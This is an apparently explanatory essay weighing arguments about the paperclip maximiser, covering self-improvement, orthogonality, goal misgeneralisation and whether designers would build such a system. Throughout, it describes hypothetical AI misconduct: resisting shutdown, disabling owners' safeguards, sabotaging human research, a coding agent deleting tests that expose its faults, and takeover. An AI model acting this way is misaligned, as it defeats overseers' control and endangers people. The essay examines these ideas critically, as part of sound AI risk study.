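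A designer could give the robot a stored response to every obstacle, but the list soon becomes impossibly long. If situations differ in 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible situations, and with 40 features, about a trillion. A robot that can predict what would happen if it pushed here or lifted there doesn't need the list, and it can work out what to do about an obstacle that nobody foresaw. Because a model is so much more compact than a list, there is good reason to expect, though no proof, that any system that copes with very varied obstacles will contain some kind of model of the world.

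Natural selection has produced organisms suited to almost every environment on Earth without predicting anything. It works by trial and error, which succeeds because most members of a large population can fail while the rest carry on. The paperclip maximiser can't rely on trial and error, because one failure that people notice may end production for good. It needs foresight to succeed the first time at things nobody has done before, such as disabling its owners' safeguards or building space probes.

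The two descriptions of the AI are therefore nearly equivalent. A process strong and versatile enough to do what happens in the story would have to predict and plan, and that is what Bostrom means by intelligence. Some people may still want to reserve the word "intelligence" for conscious understanding, or for a mind that can tell a worthwhile goal from a silly one. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI produces a series of actions that kills everyone, it makes no difference to the victims that it was "not really intelligent". That is a fair point about the danger, but it leaves open whether a system with that much foresight could keep such a trivial goal.

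### Maximisers that already exist

Some institutions already pursue a narrow goal with great energy, though no single mind directs them. Bitcoin's software, for example, pays whoever first solves a kind of puzzle. The answers have no use outside the network, yet people have designed special chips and filled warehouses with machines to find them. The software makes the puzzles harder as more machines join, so the extra effort doesn't produce more coins overall. Speedrunners, who compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, have put years of work into an equally arbitrary goal. Companies pursue profit in a similar way, though the law and the need to please customers keep them closer to what people want.

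These examples are maximisers only in a loose sense. A company doesn't rank every action by expected profit, and its staff have consciences and lives outside work. But the examples suggest that a goal unrelated to human welfare need not do much harm, and may do some good along the way. Bitcoin encouraged people to build computing hardware, and gamblers' questions led to much of the early theory of probability.

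The blogger Curtis Yarvin's thought experiment about an alien called Fnargl suggests why. Fnargl wants only gold, and he plans to leave after a thousand years with as much as he can. Nobody can hurt him, and he can kill anyone by snapping his fingers. He could send everyone to the gold mines, but miners need food and shovels, and would dig more with excavators, which other people have to make. He would do better to let people run a normal economy, with fair courts and predictable taxes paid in gold. For most of the thousand years, his subjects might live quite well under a ruler who cares nothing for them, though he would have less reason to look after them as his departure approached.

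Fnargl treats people well because he can't dig. A superintelligent maximiser could do the digging, manufacturing and research itself, so it would have no use for people. It would also have a reason to weaken them, because they would compete for the same materials and might build a rival. The good record of Bitcoin and speedrunning is therefore poor evidence about a paperclip maximiser. It does show that a narrow goal isn't dangerous by itself, and that much depends on whether the maximiser still needs people. The AI wouldn't have to be vastly superhuman to stop needing them. The Alignment Forum entry suggests that in a society that had already handed most work to machines, the first AI of roughly human generality might take over the rest with some fairly narrow trick.

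### Two meanings of recursion

In the usual telling, the AI becomes superintelligent by improving itself over and over. Writers call this *recursive self-improvement*, a term that readers may confuse with recursion in programming.

A recursive procedure in programming is one that calls itself, and programmers use such procedures every day without trouble. To find the factorial of 5, which is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, a program can multiply 5 by the factorial of 4. To find that, it multiplies 4 by the factorial of 3, and so on down to the factorial of 0, which mathematicians define as 1. This last step, the *base case*, ends the chain. Without it, the program would keep calling itself until it ran out of memory.

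Recursive self-improvement is a feedback process that the statistician I. J. Good described in the mid-1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine than people could. That machine could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Unlike recursion in programming, the process doesn't require a procedure that calls itself, and it has no base case that somebody might have left out. Whether it speeds up or slows down depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

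Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points to an AI's ability, on some imaginary scale, and each later round adds half as much as the one before:

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20

However many rounds there are, the total gain never passes 20. If each round instead adds 10% more than the last, the total is about 573 after 20 rounds and more than 11,000 after 50, and it has no limit. For a first gain of *g* and a ratio *r* between one round and the next, the total after *n* rounds is:

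g × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

The total settles at g ÷ (1 − r) when *r* is below one, and grows without limit when *r* is above one. The total can also grow without limit when the gains shrink every round, as with 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on. But that total takes 12,367 rounds to reach 100, so it is effectively limited in practice. If the gain is 10 every time, but the first round takes a month and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit within two months. No physical system could keep that up, since it would eventually run short of energy or of time to move signals.

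In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that cycles in which tools help to improve other tools usually run out quickly. If so, *r* is below one. That would rule out an endless explosion but not a dangerous one. If an AI needed a gain of only 15 to outwit everyone, a process that levelled off at 20 would be enough. The disagreement is therefore about both how fast the returns diminish and how far above human ability the AI would be when it levelled off. The catastrophe doesn't require recursion, since people might build a dangerously capable AI without it.

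### Would an AI want a stronger successor?

Bostrom's list of useful means includes both greater intelligence and unchanged goals. The two can conflict, because an AI that rebuilds itself might end up with different goals.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2017), models this conflict formally in an economy where nobody trades and the strong take what the weak have. If a paperclip AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it takes everything. If it starts with no strength and has to use resources to gain it, it keeps doing so as long as each increase brings in more resources than it uses up. Up to this point, the model reproduces the usual story.

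Gans then also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in power. The paperclip AI now has the same problem as its owners. If it switches on a power-seeking AI, that AI will be stronger and will take all the resources for its own purposes, leaving the paperclip AI unable to make any paperclips. It could make some by leaving the power-seeking AI switched off, so it does. It would still switch on AIs that do research, since they have no power to take anything from it. It has to get its wire by trading, which leaves nobody worse off.

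Gans acknowledges how much his result depends on his assumptions. If an AI could improve itself without creating a separate AI, and could commit its improved self to the old goal, the catastrophe would be possible again. He says his paper can't settle whether an AI could do that. He also doubts that the paperclip AI could write a better contract for its successor than people can write for an AI, because the successor would always see some chance that it needed more power, and so would keep the resources.

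Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, reaches a similar conclusion without Gans's two assumptions. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) applies the standard case for AI risk to an AI that is considering building a better one. If that case is sound, a stronger successor threatens the AI that builds it just as it threatens people.

Salib gives two reasons why copying its goal into a successor might not help an AI. First, the goal may refer to the AI itself. If the AI wants to make paperclips, rather than wanting paperclips to exist, a copy with the same goal is a competitor for steel. Second, training doesn't reliably produce the goal that the trainer rewards. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests,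 the AI kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it then trained a successor on the same rewards, the successor might find that casting was faster and come to value that instead. The first AI would consider the cast paperclips a waste of metal.

Salib then asks in what order AIs will acquire three abilities: seeing this danger, improving themselves, and aligning their successors. He thinks seeing the danger is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and aligning successors is the hardest. If so, an AI that could improve itself would already know the risk but could not yet align its successor, so it would wait. He predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He adds that a few such AIs might cooperate more easily than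 rival laboratories do, and might even sabotage human research to stop anyone from building a stronger AI. But he accepts that people could still build one themselves.

His first answer doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser in its usual form. Its goal is for paperclips to exist, no matter who makes them, and Salib notes that two AIs with that goal would have no conflict. The second answer applies only to methods that involve new training. An AI that copied itself or moved to faster hardware would run less risk of changing its goal. Salib thinks large groups of copies might drift from their original purpose, as companies and governments do, and that a much faster mind might develop new priorities. Both are possible, but they give an AI less reason to refuse to improve itself than the risks of new training do.

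Attitudes to risk also pose a problem. Suppose the AI can make a million paperclips without a successor. A loyal successor would make a trillion, and a disloyal one would make none. An AI that maximises the expected number of paperclips should build the successor if the chance of loyalty is better than one in a million. Fear of a bad successor would restrain a cautious agent, but not this one. Gans avoids the problem only because the successor in his model is certain to keep everything.

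Even so, the maximiser might wait. If another century of research would raise the chance of loyalty from 1% to 90%, and the steel would still be there, waiting would yield 90 times as many expected paperclips. It would rush only if it expected to lose its chance, perhaps because its owners might switch it off or a rival might get ahead. Salib's argument is therefore best read as a reason for an AI to delay when it feels secure, but that reason is weakest for an AI that people or other AIs threaten.

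### What AI research by AI shows so far

When Salib wrote, GPT-4 could explain the risks of AI but did not seem very good at machine learning research. By late 2026, researchers could measure how the best models compared with experts at part of that research.

*TasteVal* (2026) tests what Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental research taste, which is skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. It uses eight open-ended problems typical of research at leading AI laboratories. The model under test decides which experiments to run, and the same separate AI always writes the code and reports the results, so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt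 as the standard. They score a model as having twice the taste if it reaches the same score with half the computing.

The best of the 20 models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The margin is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), but even the low end is above human level. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

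That acceleration looks like the kind of growth an intelligence explosion would need. However, Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration in the models' final scores, which kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The difference may arise because scores rise slowly near the end of an attempt, so a slightly better researcher reaches the expert's score much sooner without finishing far ahead. If research in general is like that, large gains in efficiency would bring only modest gains in results, and *r* might be below one. The figures also don't separate the improvement that came from AIs from the improvement that came from human researchers with more chips and data. They show that AIs have become good at one of the inputs to AI progress, but not that their own work made them better.

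The tasks also leave out the choice of what to study, because every problem is fixed in advance. In August 2026, Anthropic tested a related skill with a benchmark called TASTE, in which models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, across 92 pairs labelled by experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Models that beat experts at carrying out a line of research may still be worse than experts at choosing one, which would slow any feedback loop without people in it.

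This doesn't look like the plateau Salib predicted. Models that match or beat experts at designing experiments work on better AI when people ask them to, even though much older models could already explain why a stronger successor might be a threat. That counts against the idea that an AI will hold back as soon as it can follow the argument. But Salib was writing about systems that pursue their own goals and can decide whether to improve themselves. In TasteVal, people chose the problems and set the budget, so his prediction has not yet had a proper test.

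## Could an intelligent system keep so trivial a goal?

Many people who hear the paperclip story can't believe that a system able to outwit everyone on Earth would use its abilities to make paperclips. They say that turning the world into paperclips is plainly stupid, so nothing that did it would count as intelligent.

The objection that an intelligent system would not keep so trivial a goal may only be about the word "intelligent", in which case a different word will do. Stuart Armstrong, in *Arguing orthogonality published form*, thinks "intelligence" has too many connotations and suggests "efficiency", and few people would see a contradiction in an efficient paperclip maker. The objection is more interesting as a claim about what such a system could do. *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a maximiser could never ask why it was making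 paperclips, and that this blind spot would spread, making the AI worse at noticing gaps in its knowledge and at connecting ideas from different fields. The post adds that an army of robots with such narrow minds would generally lose to an army that could think about its goals.

The post gives no evidence for that prediction. One commenter replied that an AI wanting things that are bad for people "is not making an intellectual mistake". If the AI believed that steel melts in boiling water, a steel kettle would prove it wrong, and the error would leave it with fewer paperclips. No experiment could show in the same way that paperclips aren't worth having.

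Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, calls the missing quality wisdom. In Chang's terms, intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal that somebody has supplied, and wisdom is the ability to question whether anyone should pursue it. A coding agent told to clean up a project might delete the tests that reveal its faults, which would make the project tidier but harder to repair. Chang concludes that designers must build wisdom in, because more intelligence won't produce it. The example shows that a limited system can have intelligence without wisdom. But for a superintelligence, Chang relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is the claim in dispute.

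People also disagree about what that thesis says. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes a weak reading from a strong one. On the weak reading, almost any goal can be combined with high intelligence. On the strong reading, a highly intelligent system is almost equally likely to have any goal. The paperclip story requires only the weak reading, and even a forecast of catastrophe requires much less than the strong one. Tarsney takes the modest position that training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular goal, so nobody should be extremely confident about its goals before using it.

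### Knowing what the makers meant

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that the AI in such stories is incoherent, whatever its values. His main example is an AI meant to make people happy that decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. The programmers protest that the plan results from a design error. A superintelligent AI would know that such errors happen, that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. Yet the AI in the example acts as if its conclusions could not be mistaken. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and says that no coherent system could combine it with knowledge of its own fallibility.

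In a longer version of the paper, Loosemore adds that an AI that ignored such obvious evidence once would probably have done so throughout its development, and he asks how it could then have become superintelligent. He expects that an AI built this way would notice the contradiction and recommend its own redesign. The new version would weigh many considerations at once, as he thinks human brains do.

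One of his readers replied in the LessWrong thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* that the AI in these stories does listen to the programmers and correctly concludes that they now regard its goal as a mistake. It carries on because nobody built it to pursue what they meant. Another reader imagined programmers who write a formula for benevolence into the code and call it B001. If the AI learns that they would have preferred a different formula, B002, that fact about the programmers gives it no reason to accept a lower score on B001.

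Loosemore's argument works when a protest gives a paperclip maximiser evidence that its plan is failing by its own standard. If an engineer says that the new alloy snaps after a week, an AI that ignored this would be irrational in just the way Loosemore describes. But the AI can agree completely with an owner who says that nobody ever wanted this many paperclips, and still keep making them, because the remark has no bearing on how many paperclips there will be.

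His argument is stronger in the nanny case. If the nanny's goal is happiness in the ordinary sense, and it has to find out what that involves, people's horror at the drip is evidence that the drip won't achieve the goal. The argument's strength therefore depends largely on whether the designers gave the AI a fixed formula or a goal it must keep learning about.

Loosemore also suggests a rule that makes the AI check its plans with the programmers before acting. Yudkowsky had objected that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore fairly asks why it didn't check with them first, since a rule covering every action would cover the rewiring too. This shows that people could build a safer AI, but an AI without the rule isn't contradicting itself.

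### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for existential risk fails because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the case to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first requires *general intelligence*, which is human ability and more, including the ability to reason about ethics and goals. The second requires *instrumental intelligence*, which only finds means to a given end.

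Could one meaning of intelligence serve for both? A chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence, but it is harmless because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off. People often step outside games. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

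Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In the usual stories, it could work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill everyone to improve its chances. Yet it apparently couldn't work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. They ask why its reasoning would stop there, and call that limit arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a superintelligence could ask whether preserving ecosystems was a better goal than making paperclips. But it would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would produce, so it would nearly always keep the one it had.

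Häggström describes an exception in which the maximiser would change its goal. A still more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal instead. The maximiser rewrites its goal at once, because doing so leads to more paperclips than refusing.

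This also gives a reason for the distinction that Müller and Cannon find arbitrary. The AI can consider any thought, but it acts only on those that bear on its goal. It could fully understand that killing everyone would cause suffering and still not see that as a reason to stop.

Müller and Cannon's paper prompted a LessWrong discussion, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, in which one commenter put the reader in the AI's place. You are trapped in a simulation, surrounded by unconscious characters, where a game of Go will decide the fate of the real human race. If white wins, humanity goes free, and if black wins, it will be tortured for ever. You would bribe the character playing black and do whatever you could to avoid being switched off. If another character told you that it was more honourable to win by superior play, you would understand the remark and ignore it. The example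 shows that someone can think well beyond the game and still care only about winning it. However, you would care about winning because of what would happen to other people, so the example doesn't show that a mind could value Go for its own sake.

The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that people revise their goals. Häggström suggests that people may do this because they are confused about what they want, and that a superintelligence wouldn't be. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Neither answer is fully convincing. Hunger strikers put a cause above their drive for food, and it is hard to see why a cause could never be a final goal.

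The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the AI couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström replied that an AI which did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, but he later admitted that this is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. His argument works for the maximiser as defined, but it doesn't show whether a trained AI would have a goal that fixed.

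Even if an AI revised its goals, it might not revise them towards kindness. Another commenter imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become much more intelligent. Each might stay loyal to their own country, because the loyalty came from personal history and not from an error in reasoning.

### Would moral knowledge change its behaviour?

Häggström thinks most of his argument would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true but doesn't rule it out, so for him the possibility lowers the risk without removing it.

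Even a superintelligence that followed the true morality might not save humanity. Suppose that morality requires maximising pleasure. The superintelligence would then turn matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best design. Bostrom once considered a compromise in which almost all the accessible universe is used to maximise pleasure and the Milky Way is set aside for us.

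Dung argues that even objective moral truths and *moral internalism* together wouldn't make a superintelligence moral. Internalism, the disputed part, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. At most 41% can have favoured both, and Dung thinks believers in objective moral truths are less likely to be internalists.

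Dung's objection concerns what internalism means. Internalists don't usually deny that a professor could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because the words "ought" and "wrong" don't have their full meaning when the professor uses them. They could say the same of an AI that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but Dung remarks that this "is not comforting."

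Another possibility is that a mind can't learn to be highly intelligent without also learning to respond to moral considerations. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests a connection of this kind, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths among other evidence. Dung replies that moral skill is different from moral motivation. He says that to refute the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities without particular final goals.

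Dung thinks today's methods suggest that an intelligent system could keep a trivial goal. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to increase a numerical reward that its designers define, and they can train it to pursue almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles for ever because doing so earned points. Dung assumes that the reward determines the system's goal. This isn't always true, since the AI that collected useless keys learned a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded, but its goal was no more sensible than theirs. Dung leaves open whether designers could use any reward they liked to train an AI that can also handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

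### The frame problem

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) offers an argument of the kind Dung asks for. Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, claims that an agent needs a rich set of values to think effectively, because values direct its attention. On this view, an AI that cared only about paperclips would be lost in irrelevant possibilities.

AI researchers call this difficulty the *frame problem*. When an AI orders wire for a factory, the price and delivery date matter, but the colour of the lorry doesn't. The lorry's height doesn't matter either, unless there is a low bridge on the road. The AI can't check whether each fact about the world matters, because it would never finish.

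Planning ahead greatly increases the number of options to compare. Heylighen takes a simplified game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns. That gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could go through all the options in either case and pick the best.

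Living things avoid the problem because evolution gave them many partly independent ways of telling good from bad. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, and a snapping twig draws its attention to a possible enemy. Language models avoid it by learning from human writing which words plausibly come next. Heylighen argues that they absorb people's values along with their knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. A language model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would consider machinery and materials, and he puts the probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero.

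He then considers a company that forces an AI to maximise one quantity anyway. He expects such an AI to be less flexible and creative, and more likely to exploit loopholes in the way its makers measure success. Above all, it would face the frame problem again. To remove every obstacle to paperclip production, it would have to consider an endless list of them, including hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. Remedies can also create new problems. Replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but brings rust, and replacing metal with concrete brings concrete rot. He concludes that such an AI is astronomically unlikely to become able to exterminate humanity.

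This is a good argument against an ideal maximiser, one that compares every possible plan and picks the best. In the discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, a commenter offered AIXI-tl, a mathematical description of a superintelligent agent, as proof that such an agent can keep a narrow goal. The commenter acknowledged that AIXI-tl needs too much computation to exist in our universe. We can learn little from such an example about machines people could build, for the reason Heylighen gives.

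But a maximiser in Yudkowsky's sense only has to prefer the best of the plans it has evaluated, and Heylighen's own example of chess shows that this can work very well. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ games. With 30 options at each move, looking ten moves ahead would mean examining about 590 trillion sequences, but keeping only the three most promising options each time would reduce that to 59,049. As Heylighen says, the program does need something like values to identify promising moves, but those values, such as the worth of a queen, serve the goal of winning. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn to notice steel, electricity and anyone reaching for the off switch. It would need a sense of what matters for making paperclips, which needn't include concern for people.

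Heylighen would answer that rules of thumb for chess don't carry over to other problems, and that language models got their broad sense of relevance from humans. This is his strongest point, but it concerns only where such a sense has come from so far. Evolution also produced animals that cope with many different surroundings, and Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness.

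Heylighen's endless list of obstacles proves less than he suggests. Factory managers don't list every possible obstacle but deal with the likely ones and repair what goes wrong, and an AI could do the same. Heylighen is right that more computing power can't make people, markets or the weather fully predictable. However, the AI's opponents would face the same uncertainty, and the AI would only need to cope better than they did.

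Heylighen's case is more persuasive as a claim about what is likely. If AIs learn most of what they know from human writing, a goal as alien as paperclips may be rare, but that doesn't justify giving it a probability of zero. He accepts that developers have to train language models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, and that users can sometimes get round this training. Such training would hardly be necessary if learning from human writing ruled out harmful answers.

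He also qualifies his reassurance at the end of the paper. If AI agents could copy themselves with variations, selection would favour the ones that spread best, whether or not they were useful to people. These agents might evolve values that conflict with ours, and might compete with us for electricity. He therefore advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate. Such an agent would be able to tell what was relevant to its own spread, but would have no need to care about human welfare.

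## Is the maximiser just a faulty program that nobody told to stop?

Even if an intelligent system could keep a goal as trivial as making paperclips, the story might still be about bad programming, because it closely resembles a familiar software fault. A simple program for making ten paperclips checks whether the count has reached ten and, if it hasn't, makes another and checks again. The check is a *stop condition*, a test that ends a program's activity. Without it, the machine keeps making paperclips until the wire runs out. This is a *runaway program*, software that goes on repeating an action after it should have stopped. Programmers would put the check back because they would see the program as broken, not as having an alien goal.

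People who see the paperclip maximiser this way make three claims:

1. Unlimited production is not a goal but the result of a missing stop condition.
2. Faulty software usually fails to do its job, and doesn't succeed at it on a vast scale.
3. People able to build a superintelligence would also be able to limit it.

The claims are most persuasive together. For the catastrophe to happen, engineers would have to get all the hard parts of the AI right, including its knowledge of the world and its ability to plan, yet fail to write a correct stop condition, which a beginner can do in a single line.

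### Why not ask for ten?

Alexander Kruel raised this objection on LessWrong in November 2010, under the name XiXiDu. A few days earlier, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, had attacked the view that an advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel attributed this view to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Kruel gave MIRI money, but he doubted that nearly every route to advanced AI led to disaster.

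Kruel asked why designers who can tell an AI what a paperclip is can't also tell it to make ten. Defining a paperclip is harder, since the AI has to know that shoes don't count and that extreme heat is bad for plastic paperclips. Kruel also argued that an AI can improve itself only if it can measure its output against an exact specification. An AI that was very good at improving itself would therefore have a detailed specification, and he saw no reason for it to omit limits on time, space and resources. He considered self-improvement the largest and most complicated part of the design, and expected most projects to fail at it long before a missing limit could matter. He also didn't see why an AI with no goals beyond its instructions would do more than they required.

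Other users replied that faulty software often works. It may work only in perfect conditions, use too much memory, or have unwanted side effects. One user gave the example of a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold, and an attacker may use the excess to take control of the computer. This fault is a major security problem because the programs that contain it work well enough for companies to release them.

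We can infer little about the risk of a maximiser from the general unreliability of software, because people discard software that doesn't work and try again. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts to build a superintelligence, 990 produce an AI that does nothing useful, nine produce one that works within limits, and one produces an AI that works without limits. Harmless failure is then 990 times as likely as the dangerous kind on any single attempt, but the engineers keep trying until an AI works. Unless somebody notices the problem in time, there is a one in ten chance that the first working AI will have no limits. The risk therefore depends on how often a *working* AI lacks a limit.

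Nobody in the exchange had a good estimate of that figure. One user thought that a team launching a self-improving AI at that time could not honestly claim more than 95% to 99% confidence in its goal system, and that a 1% to 5% chance of extinction was far too high. Kruel agreed, and said he was disputing only the idea that disaster was almost certain, not that there was a considerable risk.

Another user suggested that the two sides were imagining different machines. Kruel pictured an AI that completes a task and then displays a message, while his critics pictured one that maximises a utility function indefinitely, with any constraints included as penalties.

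Kruel's machine stops when its task is done, so it would produce paperclips endlessly only if it had a fault. The critics' machine is a maximiser, whose task is never done because stopping is hardly ever expected to produce the most paperclips. Its code has no missing line or broken loop. The machine runs exactly as its designers wrote it, though they may have made a terrible mistake in choosing that design.

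One of Kruel's examples mixes the two designs. He imagined telling an AI to become as good as possible at Formula 1, so that it was faster than any human driver. He argued that an AI clever enough to learn the sport would notice that it has rules, and asked why it would keep improving once it had beaten everyone. Being faster than any human is a goal with a finishing point, but the AI was also told to become as good as possible, which has none. Another user pointed out that the rules don't cover everything. The AI could buy the other teams and fire their best drivers, or engineer a virus that slows human reactions, and then win without breaking any rule of the race.

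Designers do have a choice, which counts in Kruel's favour. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an AI that maximises a utility function will not necessarily take over everything it can reach. That conclusion needs further assumptions, such as that the AI cares about the unlimited future, has no rules it must keep to, and always gains something from more resources. In the 2010 exchange, one user also proposed a utility function in which each extra paperclip is worth less and costs more. Someone replied that such an AI would still want to protect itself against deactivation. Whether a limit would hold a maximiser back is a separate question, since even an AI told to make ten paperclips could keep checking its work endlessly.

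Kruel later attributed much of the disagreement to definitions. He accepted that an AI would be dangerous if it already had goals, foresight and an unlimited ability to improve itself. But he expected researchers to build a long series of weaker systems first and to learn from them how to limit the stronger ones. Researchers have built weaker systems first, but that helps only if the weaker systems have the same faults as the stronger ones and people notice those faults.

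### Would anyone build one?

Kruel argued about what engineers could do, and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument about what they would do in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He calls the paperclip story and others like it "self-refuting" because they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to transmute elements but too stupid to avoid elementary misunderstandings. In his view, intelligence is the ability to choose the action that best satisfies several conflicting goals, so that ability isn't an extra that engineers might forget to install. He grants that one can always imagine a malevolent, tamperproof computer with power over everything, and he advises against building one.

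He has also said that nobody designs a complex technology to serve one purpose regardless of the consequences, and that even his food processor has a safety guard.

The point about the AI's stupidity is close to Loosemore's, and the same answer applies, that an AI can understand what people meant without having a goal that gives it a reason to comply. *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares such an AI to an excellent driver who doesn't want to go anywhere you care about. Pinker is right that people will want AIs that can balance many aims. But a paperclip maximiser also has to make trade-offs, such as speed against the risk of discovery, and it makes them all by choosing the option it expects to produce the most paperclips.

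Pinker has better evidence for his point about the designers. Deaths in industry, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits a culture of safety, in which governments and engineers studied accident statistics and changed regulations and designs in response. Kruel made a similar argument about software. He noted that Windows 8 crashed much less than Windows 95, and argued that a team still careless enough to overlook a fatal error in its AI wouldn't be good enough to build one that could take over the world.

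A LessWrong user answered Kruel with the example of Chernobyl, where people knew how to build a nuclear power station but failed to make it safe. The example shows that people can have one skill without the other, though it also fits Pinker's account, since engineers elsewhere learned from the disaster. But people can only learn this way if someone survives to study the accident. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that the failures Bostrom calls "malignant" involve human extinction and so allow no second try.

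Pinker could reply that engineers develop AI in small steps, so minor accidents will come first. That is reasonable if the minor accidents reveal the fault. A maximiser running one small factory might not reveal it, because it would look like a good manager as long as it could do little more than cut waste and find cheaper wire. A test would have to give it the chance to do harm, or let the testers examine its goal directly.

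Others still defend something like Pinker's position. *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, assumes that AI will follow the patterns of earlier technologies unless there is specific evidence that it won't. Yet it also mentions a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law, evidently after too little testing. The failure was minor, but it shows that organisations don't always test systems properly before using them.

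In Yudkowsky's version of the story, nobody sets out to build a machine that cares only about paperclips. Advice not to build one is sensible for anyone considering it, but in this version it is useful only if the developers can recognise what they have built.

### Faults that leave the machinery working

Kruel had another argument that faults are harmless. An AI given a vague or incoherent goal might be unable to tell success from failure, and then perhaps it wouldn't work at all. Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, replied on LessWrong by asking whether a failure to make a powerful optimiser safe would also reliably stop it from optimising for anything, as it would have to for bad design to protect us.

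Bensinger also warned Kruel against switching between the claim that superintelligence is too hard to make and the claim that it would probably be safe if somebody made it. Evidence that AI is difficult to make supports only the first claim.

His own answer relied on a very broad definition of a goal as whatever outcome a system tends to produce. By that definition, an AI that made paperclips on some days and destroyed them on others would have an odd goal. Another user objected that volcanoes would then have goals too. The objection seems right, but the question is a good one whatever we mean by "goal".

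The answer may depend on where the fault is. *Superintelligence 12* gives the example of a satellite navigation device, which will guide you competently to the wrong place if you type in the wrong address, but probably won't work if its wires are connected wrongly. Bostrom likewise expected many failed AIs not to do much. The ones to worry about are those whose machinery works but whose goal is wrong.

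OpenAI researchers had an accident of this kind, which they described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. Human raters picked the best of four continuations, and a second program, the *reward model*, learned from their choices to predict how people would rate new text. Training then pushed the language model towards text with a high predicted rating. To keep it from drifting into nonsense that happened to score well, the researchers subtracted a penalty for departing from the way the original model wrote:

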